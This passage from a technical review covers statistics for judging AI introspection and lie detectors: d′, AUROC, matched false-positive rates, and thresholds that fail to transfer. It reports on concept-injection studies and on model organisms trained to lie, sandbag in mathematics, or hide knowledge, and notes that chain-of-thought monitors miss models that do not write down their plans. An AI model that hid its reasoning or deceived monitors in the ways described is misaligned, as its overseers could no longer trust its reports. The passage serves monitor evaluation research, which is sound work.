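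With few trials, a tiny difference can look like real detection. In one of Ferrara's smaller tests, Gemma-2-9B had a d′ of 0.53 over 88 pairs of altered and sham runs, but an AUROC of only 0.511. Two yes answers on the altered runs and none on the shams would produce these numbers. When a model rarely changes its answer, Ferrara relies on the AUROC and the confidence interval rather than d′.

### False alarms across Claude models

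Lindsey compared the production models with "helpful-only" variants, which were trained to refuse fewer requests, and with base models, which have only been trained to predict text.

| Model type | False alarms on control trials | Score after subtracting the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Production | None in 100 trials | Highest for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| Helpful-only | Many in some variants | Significantly above zero for the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 |
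| Base | Fairly high rates | Not above zero for any model |

Subtracting the false positive rate leaves the production models' scores unchanged and lowers the scores of models that often claim detections on control trials. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 then score highest. Among the other models, scores are not strongly related to general capability. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to good performance on this task.

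Lindsey's score is stricter than TPR − FPR for detection alone, because a success requires naming the right concept, while a false alarm requires only a claim of detection. Suppose a base model claims a detection on 60% of injected trials and 30% of control trials, but names the right concept on only 5% of injected trials. Its TPR − FPR for detection is +0.30, but its score under Lindsey's rule is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. A base model with a score below zero could therefore still be detecting some injections. A judge that miscodes denials as detections can also raise the FPR, and 100 control trials without a false alarm don't rule out a low false-alarm rate.

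### Injections that raise the yes-rate

Control trials reveal a model's general tendency to say yes, but not a tendency created by the injection. Suppose a model's raw score (logit) for YES is normally 3 lower than its score for NO, and an injection raises the YES score by 4 whatever the question. The model will say no on every control trial and yes on every injected trial. Its d′ will be as high as the number of trials allows, even though the injection would also make it say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat.

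To test whether injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, experimenters inject the same vectors and ask unrelated control questions that the model normally answers no to. Lindsey tried this with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers. The answers became incoherent at high injection strengths, but not at the strength he used in the main experiment.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, such as "The door opens slowly". They added a concept vector to the activations for that sentence only, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, to be answered YES or NO. They tested ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths.

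Without an injection, the logit difference (YES minus NO) was −3.96, so the model strongly favoured NO. To correct for this preference, they subtracted the baseline:

adjusted difference = difference with injection − difference without injection

A positive adjusted difference counted as a detection. With the strongest injection at the first layer, the adjusted accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is not the accuracy of the model's written answers. The average adjusted difference at this setting was +3.19, which leaves a raw difference of −3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77, so on average the model still favoured NO.

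They then repeated the injections with factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The difference rose by 3.22, slightly more than it did for the question about injected thoughts. The table gives the average shift over all five strengths at some of the layers they tested.

| Injection layer | Shift on the detection question | Shift on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
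| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of .999 and an average difference of −0.01 logits. Their nearly equal size is stronger evidence against detection than the correlation, which would be just as high if the detection question always moved twice as far. The apparent detections came from a change that affected all the yes/no questions alike. *Introspection or confusion?* reports a similar pattern in Mistral 22B and in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

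### Logits, answer rates and the choice of control question

Lindsey counted yes answers, whereas Hahami and colleagues measured logits. Sridharan (2026) argues in *Introspection or Entropy* that these two measures can lead to different conclusions. If YES and NO are the only possible answers, a logit difference of D gives YES a probability of 1/(1 + e^−D). An increase in D from −8 to −4 raises this probability from 0.03% to 1.8%, so the model still answers no almost every time. The same increase from −2 to +2 raises it from 12% to 88%. Counting yes answers to a control question with a very obvious answer can therefore miss a large shift in logits.

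Lindsey's control does not rule out a hidden shift of this kind, and Sridharan's argument does not show that one occurred. Opus 4.1 never gave a false alarm, so it must also have started with a strong preference for no on the detection question. Determining whether a shift occurred would require the model's logits for both kinds of question.

Sridharan compared the two shifts in 14 open-weight models. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question only 0.013 logits further towards YES than answers to the factual questions. But the difference ranged from +4.14 logits for Qwen-1.7B to −2.83 for Qwen-32B, so the near-perfect match in Llama-3.1-8B is not a general rule.

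The size of the shift depended mainly on how confident the model was before injection. Injection tended to move a strong preference for either answer towards zero. Sridharan also asked questions whose correct answer was yes, such as "Is the Earth round?", to check that the shift was not simply a bias towards yes. Logit differences that started out strongly positive moved towards NO. Injection seems mostly to make these models less certain, which looks like a bias towards yes when the correct answer to every control question is no.

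In another test, Sridharan asked a similar question about a thought on one particular topic, and injected either that concept or a very different one. No model shifted significantly further towards YES when the injected concept matched the question. This is a good test of whether a "yes" depends on the injected content, because both conditions involve an injection, so a general effect of injecting a vector cannot produce a gap between them.

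Some experiments have found effects that are more specific to questions about introspection. In *Latent Introspection*, the researchers injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on introspection questions, and changed it by less than 0.2 points on questions with an obvious answer. However, injection also raised the probability by up to 25.8 points on "confusing" questions, which have a clear answer that the model often gets wrong. In several conditions, the probability changed more on these questions than on the introspection questions.

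The wording of the control question also matters. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald asked two large models 20 factual questions, with 750 injected trials per question. They found little sign of a bias towards yes, except that Llama said yes to "Do snakes have eyelids?" in 11.2% of trials. But the models said yes far more often to absurd questions that resembled the introspection prompt. A useful set of controls would include questions that start from about the same logit difference as the detection question, and some that share its vocabulary but have a false premise.

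### Tasks that a bias towards yes cannot solve

Another approach avoids yes/no questions. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and took the number with the highest logit as its choice. They repeated this with the injection in each of the ten positions, so a preference for any one number could not raise the average score.

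With injections at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The highest accuracy reported for layer 4 was 65%, and from layer 11 onwards accuracy was at or below chance.

In the second task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, but averaged 47% for injections at layers 15 to 30.

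These results show that the model's answer can depend on where an injection is and how strong it is, even in a model whose yes/no answers were uninformative. They also suggest a possible mechanism. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 (the components that move information between tokens) shifted their attention most towards the injected sentence. The right answer then emerged gradually. In a version with five sentences, the logit lens recovered it from the activations 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. A late injection leaves too few layers for this process.

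The same mechanism supports a reader's objection to *Introspection via localization*, an earlier experiment with five sentences. Some injections might make the model write the number of the injected sentence regardless of the question, and moving the injection through all the positions does not rule this out. A control could use the same injections but ask a different question, such as which sentence mentions an animal. If the answers still shifted towards the injected sentence, high accuracy in the original experiment would not show that the model was answering the question about injected thoughts.

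*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) repeated both tasks on six models. With five sentences and the best layer and strength for each model, Llama-3B located the injection about 65% of the time and Llama-8B about 88%, while Llama-1B did no better than chance (20%). Results at the best setting can misrepresent typical performance. With ten sentences and results averaged over all settings, Llama-8B was right only 16.8% of the time.

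They also trained the models to locate injections. Averaged over all settings, Llama-1B's accuracy with ten sentences rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. A variant of the training raised its accuracy at comparing injection strengths, a task it was not trained on, from 30.2% to 52.2%. That is about what guessing would give, so the better evidence for the generalization they describe is the model's accuracy at its best setting, which rose from 49.9% to 100%.

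### From choices to AUROC

Researchers can sometimes compare these accuracies directly with a probe's AUROC. In a two-alternative task, an observer sees one positive and one negative case and must say which is positive. By the area theorem, an unbiased observer's accuracy on this task equals the AUROC for the same cases.

*A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* derives this result for nerve cells, and the argument applies to any score. Suppose the negative case has a score of t. The observer chooses correctly if the positive case scores above t, and the chance of this is the TPR at a threshold of t. Averaging over all the negative cases means averaging the TPR over the values of the FPR, which gives the area under the ROC curve:

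two-alternative accuracy = ∫ TPR d(FPR) = AUROC

*Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* states the theorem with the condition that the assumptions are reasonable. The observer must choose the case with the higher score, without favouring a position and without adding errors in the comparison. The two scores must also be independent, and each must have the same distribution that it would have if the observer judged that case alone. If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, the AUROC also gives d′:

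AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a point on the standard normal curve back into a share of the area.

Bias toward one answer can completely hide a model's sensitivity. A model that always answers "1" scores 50% on balanced pairs, however well its activations separate them. Hahami and colleagues reduced this problem in the strength comparison by subtracting the model's normal preference between "1" and "2".

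Even so, both sentences had an injection, so by the theorem the 83% would be the AUROC for telling strong injections from weak ones, not for detecting whether an injection occurred. The independence condition is also doubtful, because the model processes the second sentence with the first already in its context. The matching probe comparison would use activations from the same pairs of sentences and count how often the more strongly injected one scored higher.

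Ten-way accuracy needs a further conversion, because the right sentence must outscore nine others instead of one. Assume again that the scores are independent and normal, with equal widths. The chance of a correct choice among m options is:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

φ(x − d′) is the density of the injected sentence's score at x, and Φ(x)^(m − 1) is the chance that all the other scores are lower. An accuracy of 88% among ten sentences gives a d′ of about 2.9 and an AUROC of 0.98, while 88% among five sentences gives an AUROC of 0.96. Even a ten-way accuracy of 50% would correspond to about 0.85.

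These conversions depend on the shape of the distributions. When the model chooses the wrong sentence, the injected one might rank anywhere from second-highest to lowest, so an accuracy of 88% means the injected sentence outscores between 88% and 98.7% of the other sentences in its own trials. If the researcher has saved the scores for all ten options, it is better to compute this share directly.

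### Showing that reports are at chance

Ferrara tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters on questions from 12 standard benchmarks. His main comparison used 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The pooled AUROC of the models' reports was 0.5007, because the models said yes only 0.14 percentage points more often on altered runs than on sham runs.

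With so many pairs, even this difference was statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval for d′ was 0.0017 to 0.0062). An ordinary significance test would have supported the claim that these models detect alterations, although the effect is far too small to be useful. Conversely, a useful effect might fail to reach significance in a small sample.

An equivalence test asks instead whether the effect is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a margin δ and tests two hypotheses, that the AUROC is at least 0.5 + δ and that it is at most 0.5 − δ. Rejecting both places the AUROC within δ of chance. Ferrara reported the smallest margin that his data supported:

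δ = (AUROC − 0.5) + z(1 − α) × standard error

α is the error rate that the researcher accepts. The data excluded an advantage of 0.15 percentage points at p < .0001 and of 0.11 points at p < .05, but not one of 0.1 points (p = .081).

The bound of 0.15 points covers only random variation between runs. Ferrara had dropped a pair whenever either reply was unreadable, and unreadable replies were more common on altered runs. When he instead counted unreadable replies as no evidence of a change, the pooled d′ went from 0.004 to −0.122. His choice of scoring rule therefore affected the result much more than sampling error did. The reports are not above chance in any useful sense under either rule, but the bound holds only when pairs with unreadable replies are dropped.

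A result at chance could also mean that the test cannot register detection. To check this, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham runs to report the alterations. He tested this positive control on 100 new directions, and it was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. This gives a d′ of 5.15, the highest possible with that many trials. The test can therefore register a report when a model has learned to make one.

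The original models' activations also contained information about whether a run was altered or sham. Linear probes at the altered layer classified 48 held-out activations with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At layers 20 and 24, the probes made no errors for either model.

Ferrara also disturbed the models' activations with random directions, and the results complicate his overall null result. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of those runs, compared with 6.7% of runs with the intended alteration and 4 of 88 sham runs. Compared with the sham runs, the rate for random directions would give a d′ of about 1.4. Ferrara interprets such results as a response to general disturbance. We can't tell whether GLM-4-9B detected something or only became more likely to say yes without testing it on unrelated yes/no questions under the same disturbance.

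### AUROC for the report, accuracy for the probe

Ferrara gives an AUROC for the reports and accuracies for the probes. The AUROC of a yes/no report equals its balanced accuracy, so 0.5007 means 50.07% correct on equal numbers of altered and sham runs. This figure can reasonably be compared with 95.8% or 75.0% if the probes' test sets were also balanced.

Accuracy understates how well a probe ranks the runs because it uses only one threshold. Under the equal-width normal model, accuracy at the best threshold is Φ(d′/2), while AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). An accuracy of 95.8% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, and 75.0% to about 0.83. These AUROCs are estimates, and computing them from the probe's scores would avoid assuming equal-width normal distributions.

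The distinction matters for Qwen2.5-7B, which always gave the same yes/no answer but varied in its stated confidence. Its average confidence that nothing had changed was 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on shams, so a researcher could use low confidence as a weak detection score. The AUROC of that score was 0.647, which should be compared with the probe's AUROC of about 0.99 rather than the probe's accuracy of 95.8%. However, 0.647 was the highest result among eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it.

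The drop in confidence also needs a control question, because an alteration might make the model less confident about everything, much as injections moved strong yes/no preferences towards zero in Sridharan's models. Sham runs cannot rule this out because they contain no alteration. If confidence in an unrelated factual answer fell by the same amount, the 0.647 would still measure a real difference between altered and sham runs, but it would not be evidence that the model was reporting on its own computation.

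## How are thresholds and false-positive rates matched across methods?

A researcher can set a probe's false-positive rate (FPR) to any value by moving its threshold, but a yes/no report has a single FPR, determined by the model's answers. If a probe detects 75% of injections and a model reports 50% of them, we can't tell which is better without knowing both FPRs, because the probe might reach 75% only by also flagging half of the controls.

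### Three ways to match the rates

The simplest way to match the two methods is to read the probe's true-positive rate (TPR) at the report's FPR. In the earlier example of ten trials, the probe detected 75% of the injections at the report's FPR of 17%, while the report detected 50%. This comparison assumes that both were tested on the same controls and that the report's FPR is accurate. It also covers only one rate, so a comparison at 17% tells little to someone who can tolerate only 1% false alarms.

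Matching false-positive rates works badly when the self-report gives no false positives, because the probe's threshold must then lie above the highest control score. Adding controls can raise that score but not lower it, so the probe's TPR falls or stays the same. The report's TPR doesn't change as long as the report still gives no false positives. A comparison "at 0% FPR" therefore favours the report more as the number of controls grows.

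Another way is to derive a graded score from the report and set a threshold on it, as for a probe. The score can be the logit difference between YES and NO, the share of yes answers in repeated samples, or a judge's grade. This method assumes that the score ranks trials by the same evidence that the answer is based on. The new threshold may also count as detections some trials on which the model wrote "no". A monitor with access to the model's probabilities can use such a score, but a user who reads only the text cannot.

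Graded scores can be too coarse to match a false-positive rate (FPR) exactly. Suppose a judge gives 4% of the controls a grade of 10 and another 5% a grade of 9. Its FPR can be 4% or 9%, but no threshold gives 5%.

Random mixing fills such gaps. The researcher uses operating point A on a randomly chosen share λ of the trials and operating point B on the rest, which gives average rates of:

FPR = λ · FPR(A) + (1 − λ) · FPR(B)

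TPR = λ · TPR(A) + (1 − λ) · TPR(B)

The judge reaches an FPR of 5% if it flags every 10 and a random fifth of the 9s. For a yes/no report, a researcher can mix the answers with a rule that always answers no (TPR and FPR of 0%) or one that always answers yes (TPR and FPR of 100%). To lower the report's FPR from 17% to 5% in the ten trials, the researcher keeps a random 30% of its yes answers and changes the rest to no, which also lowers its TPR from 50% to 15%.

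| FPR | TPR of the self-report | TPR of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% (mixed with "always no") | 57.5% (thresholds 2.0 and 1.0 mixed) |
| 17% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% (mixed with "always yes") | 100% |

Mixing assumes only that the random choice is independent of the trial and that the goal is to compare average rates. But it discards correct and false yes answers at the same rate. If the model's probabilities contain any information about which answers are right, discarding the least certain ones would work better. The mixed TPR is a lower bound on the TPR that a graded version of the report could achieve.

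Sometimes an experiment supplies two measured operating points for the same kind of report. For example, in Macar and colleagues' experiment, Gemma3-27B had a TPR of 10.8% with no false alarms. When its refusal direction was suppressed, it had a TPR of 63.8% at an FPR of 7.3%. Randomly mixing answers from the two versions to reach an FPR of 1% gives a TPR of about 18%, whereas mixing the modified version's answers with "always no" would give only 9%.

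### How many controls does a low rate need?

A record without false alarms does not mean that the true FPR is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarm in n independent control trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Controls without a false alarm | 95% upper limit on the FPR |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
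| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Lindsey found no false positives in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true FPR of up to 3.0%. To show that a report's FPR is at most 1%, a researcher needs 299 control trials with no false positives, or 473 with one.

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher uses controls to choose a probe's threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest number of independent controls m that can guarantee an FPR of α, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong:

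m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, an FPR of 10% requires 29 controls and an FPR of 5% requires 59. Gao had only 23 controls in a test of an AI agent that carried out tasks in a web browser. Even a threshold above all 23 control scores might have a true FPR of 12%. Gao therefore set no threshold for that monitor and did not count the resulting absence of alarms as an FPR of 0%.

These formulas assume independent controls. Twenty sampled answers to each of five prompts make 100 answers, but they may give little more information about the FPR than five independent trials would.

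Both methods also need to count false alarms over the same unit. A self-report might consist of one question at the end of a conversation, while a probe scores every turn and flags the conversation if any turn exceeds the threshold. If each turn has a false-positive rate of p and the turns are independent, the rate for a conversation of k turns is:

FPR per conversation = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Over ten turns, a false-positive rate of 1% per turn becomes 9.6% per conversation, and 5% becomes 40.1%. To compare the probe with the report, the researcher should set the probe's threshold using its highest score from each control conversation.

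### Where does a threshold come from?

A probe trained with logistic regression has a default threshold of 0.5, and a yes/no answer has a default threshold at a logit difference of zero. Neither is set to give a particular false-positive rate, but some researchers still use the default. For example, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite a monitor by Wilhelm and colleagues with a constant threshold of 0.5.

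A better way to set the threshold is to use a validation set of labelled examples that are similar to the test data but separate from them. The researcher chooses the threshold on this set and keeps it fixed during the test. This works if the negatives in both sets have the same distribution of scores, which even a careful split does not ensure. Gao built probes that predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. For one probe, the threshold was set using 100 negative validation cases, with an upper limit of 8.9% on the false-positive rate. It then flagged 14 of 75 negative test cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least this high would have been only 0.2%.

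If researchers have no suitable negatives, for instance because they don't know what kind of lie to expect, they can use unrelated control data, usually ordinary chat responses. They then choose the threshold that flags 1% of the control data. This assumes that honest answers in the test situation get about the same scores as ordinary chat.

Finally, a researcher can set the threshold on the test data. The FPR then matches the researcher's target exactly, but a deployed monitor would not have the test labels. If the researcher picks the threshold that makes the probe look best, the probe also gains an advantage over a yes/no report. In the ten trials, the best threshold was 1.0, but another ten trials might have a different best threshold, and the probe would do worse on them at 1.0.

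### A 1% threshold and its correction

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, is a well-known precedent for using unrelated chat data in lie detection. They trained linear probes on pairs of examples in which the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, and scored each response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

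Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the method at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the published performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the method described in the original paper.

The described method averages the token scores within each control response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the control responses, took the 99th percentile as the threshold, and applied it to the averages of whole responses. When Cooney and colleagues followed the described method, the TPR on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

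The TPR can fall only if the corrected threshold is higher, so the released code's threshold must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of the control responses. This is surprising, because individual token scores usually vary more than averages do, which would make the pooled threshold too high.

Differences in length could have this effect. Suppose that 98 of 100 control responses have 200 tokens each, with every token scoring between −1 and 1. The other two have only five tokens each, and their averages are 2.5 and 3. The two short responses supply only ten of the 19,610 tokens in the pool, so the pool's 99th percentile is at most 1. A threshold of 1 flags both short responses, or 2% of the controls. Flagging only 1% requires a threshold of at least 2.5. A lie with an average score of 2 would be detected at the first threshold but not at the second. Cooney and colleagues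 do not report whether short responses caused the discrepancy in the real data.

The threshold code may not explain the entire difference. According to Shire and Kim, the original probe had an AUROC above 0.998 against control responses. A probe that detects 73.2% of lies at an FPR of 1% detects no more than that at any lower FPR, so its AUROC cannot exceed 1 − 0.01 × 0.268, or about 0.997. The original AUROC and the corrected TPR therefore can't come from exactly the same scores and controls.

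Cooney and colleagues report that the original paper described the choice of threshold as unstable: small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large changes in the share of lies detected. When nearly all responses score well below the threshold, the few highest control scores determine its value.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

Even a correctly calculated threshold can fail on new data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. The benchmark sets each threshold to flag 1% of a model's responses to Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions.

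In one dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that they know it. A probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ranked these lies well above the honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.936. But at the Alpaca threshold, the score that 1% of the Alpaca responses exceeded, it flagged none of the 139 lies. Its balanced accuracy of 0.500 means that it flagged essentially none of the honest answers either.

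The opposite failure also occurs. Averaged over five datasets, the Alpaca threshold flagged between 3% and 23% of honest answers, depending on the detector. The table gives results for four detectors:

- a supervised probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions;
- a persona direction, the difference between average activations while the model played deceptive roles and honest ones;
- a knowledge direction, the difference between activations on the same denial of knowledge after questions the model can answer and questions nobody can;
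- the sum of the scores for the persona and knowledge directions, after rescaling.

| Detector | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold | Lies caught when 1% of each dataset's honest answers are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 28% | 3% | 32% |
| Persona direction | 41% | 3% | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Sum of the two directions | 47% | 7% | 38% |

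When both methods flag 1% of honest answers, the supervised probe catches more lies than the knowledge direction. At the Alpaca threshold, the knowledge direction catches more, 34% compared with 28%, but it also flags nearly eight times as many honest answers. Two methods with thresholds described as "1% FPR" can therefore have different false-positive rates on the test's honest answers, and those are the rates to compare.

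This problem may not show up in balanced accuracy. Setting the thresholds on each dataset changed average balanced accuracy by 0.03 or less for the detectors where Al Zami and colleagues report it.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on new harmless data. The paper warns that real users' prompts can differ considerably from the curated instructions researchers usually use to set thresholds.

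A change to the model can also shift the scores, even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then kept the probe and threshold but replaced the model with a newer or further-trained version. The FPR at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because a shift that moves nearly all the scores together barely affects it.

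Shire and Kim corrected the threshold without new labels. They scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and chose the threshold again, which returned the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons where they report this test. Anyone who trains a model organism should do the same, because fine-tuning is an update of this kind and a threshold from the unmodified model may no longer give the same FPR.

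### Four lie detectors, two kinds of threshold

Cooney and colleagues ran the largest comparison of a text-reading judge with probes, testing four detectors on prompted lies and on models trained to lie.

The chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's answer and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt so that the judge couldn't see any instruction to lie. The judge rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied, and a score of 8 or more counted as a lie. The researchers chose this threshold by judgement and did not tune it on validation data.

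The logprob classifier was based on earlier work by Pacchiardi and colleagues. After each response, the researchers asked 50 unrelated yes/no questions and recorded the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each, without using any free text. A logistic classifier combined these 50 differences into one score.

For the logprob classifier and the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes, the threshold was the score that 1% of Alpaca responses exceeded. The Apollo probe followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method and averaged its score over the tokens of the answer, excluding the reasoning. The Did-You-Lie probe used the activation at the model's yes/no answer to a follow-up question about whether it had just lied. Its training examples included models that had lied and then either confessed or denied it. To set this probe's threshold, the researchers also asked the follow-up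 question after each Alpaca response.

Varied Deception, a test built for prompted lies, uses general-knowledge questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. It has 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. For trained lies, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B were fine-tuned into 13 model organisms with hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, underperforming in mathematics, or knowing the user's gender while denying it.

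The table gives balanced accuracy for prompted lies on the two unmodified models and for trained lies on the organisms.

| Detector | Threshold | Qwen 3.5 27B, prompted | Qwen 3.6 27B, prompted | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | Grade of at least 8 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Logprob classifier | 1% of Alpaca responses | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | 1% of Alpaca responses | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
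| Did-You-Lie probe | 1% of Alpaca responses | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

In their summary, Cooney and colleagues give medians for prompted lying of 0.85 for both the logprob classifier and the Apollo probe, and 0.81 for the Did-You-Lie probe. They describe these as results on the same models, but the medians don't match the separate results for the two base models, where the Did-You-Lie probe lost more than the summary suggests.

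The judge's 0.82 and the Apollo probe's 0.52 were not measured at a matched FPR. The judge's cut-off has no target FPR, while the probe's threshold is deliberately strict. A strict threshold limits balanced accuracy. At an FPR of 1%, balanced accuracy equals (TPR + 0.99)/2, which stays close to 0.5 unless the probe catches many lies.

On the trained organisms, both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 would give a TPR of about 9% at an FPR of 1%. Balanced accuracy would then be 0.54, compared with 0.68 at the best possible threshold. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is therefore roughly what a strict threshold would produce, and does not show that its scores contained no information about the lies. Under the same assumption, the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 would correspond to an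 FPR of about 13%, so its Alpaca threshold may have been much less strict on the organisms than intended. These are rough estimates, because medians over several organisms need not fit one pair of distributions. The methods could be matched directly by measuring the judge's FPR on the organisms' honest answers and setting both probes' thresholds to give the same FPR.

The threshold explains only part of the probes' poor performance, since their AUROCs were also lower than on prompted lies. To find out whether the hidden behaviour or the training was responsible, Cooney and colleagues prompted unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B to know the user's gender and deny it. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 and the logprob classifier's was 0.51, so both failed even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its lower score on the organisms came from the training.

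### Why the labels favour the judge

Cooney and colleagues counted an answer as a lie only if the chain of thought gave a clear sign that the model believed the opposite. They removed every answer without one. The judge then read the same chain of thought.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals its actual belief in its reasoning for 60 of them. The judge catches 54 of those 60 and only 4 of the other 40, for a TPR of 58%. A probe that doesn't depend on the reasoning catches 18 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, or 30% of each. If the researchers keep only the 60 lies where the reasoning reveals the belief, the probe's TPR stays at 30%, but the judge's rises to 90% because the filter removes 36 of the 42 lies it missed.

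The organisms' training had a similar effect. The researchers prompted the models to reason openly about the hidden behaviour and deny it only in the answer, then trained the organisms on the resulting text. A model that learned to deceive in some other way might not write down its plans.

Results on prompted lies also indicate how much the judge relies on written reasoning. On Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, which do not write a separate chain of thought, the judge's balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Apollo probe's was between 0.74 and 0.84. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on Qwen3-4B and 0.87 on Qwen3-8B, which can write out their reasoning and have general capability ratings close to Llama's, so low capability alone doesn't explain the judge's failure on the other models.

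Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the organisms acted on their trained beliefs in new tasks. For example, they asked the gender organisms to translate sentences into languages where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. This makes it more plausible that the organisms hold the beliefs, but the answers that the filter removed are still missing. A fairer test would use only such tasks to establish the belief, and would keep every denial, whatever the reasoning contained.

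### False confessions from an unmodified model

A simpler detector would ask the model whether it has a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues tried this with unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on which many earlier model organisms are based. It falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives (18%) and 3 of 11 about deliberate underperformance (27%). It also falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the 40 questions about each of four other hidden behaviours.

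The rates from the two smaller sets are very uncertain. For 3 false confessions in 11 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 61%. Gemma 3 27B gave no false confessions on the same 11 questions, but this rules out only rates above about 24%. The four sets of 40 questions are better evidence that models differ. On those 160 questions, Llama gave 31 false confessions, Qwen 3.5 27B gave one, and Qwen 3.6 27B gave four.

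For Llama, a probe with an FPR of 1% and a self-report with an FPR near 20% are far from matched. The right controls for the self-report are the unmodified model's answers to the same questions. Cooney and colleagues asked about hidden objectives in a Llama model organism trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. Their published list includes 11 questions where a confession would have been correct. The organism said yes to three of them, and the unmodified model, for which every yes was wrong, said yes to four.

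## How much does the result depend on the wording of the question?

A matched false-positive rate applies only to the wording used to match it. A different wording can make the model more likely to say yes on every trial, or better at telling injected trials from control trials. The table illustrates both effects, assuming the normal distributions that underlie d′.

| Wording | FPR | TPR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
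| Original | 2% | 15% | 1 |
| Reworded, model readier to say yes | 16% | 50% | 1 |
| Reworded, model better at telling trials apart | 2% | 48% | 2 |

The experimenter could have got the same result as the first rewording by lowering the threshold on the original question, so only the second rewording improved on the original question. The TPRs alone don't show this difference, because they are similar for both rewordings.

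### A document about introspection

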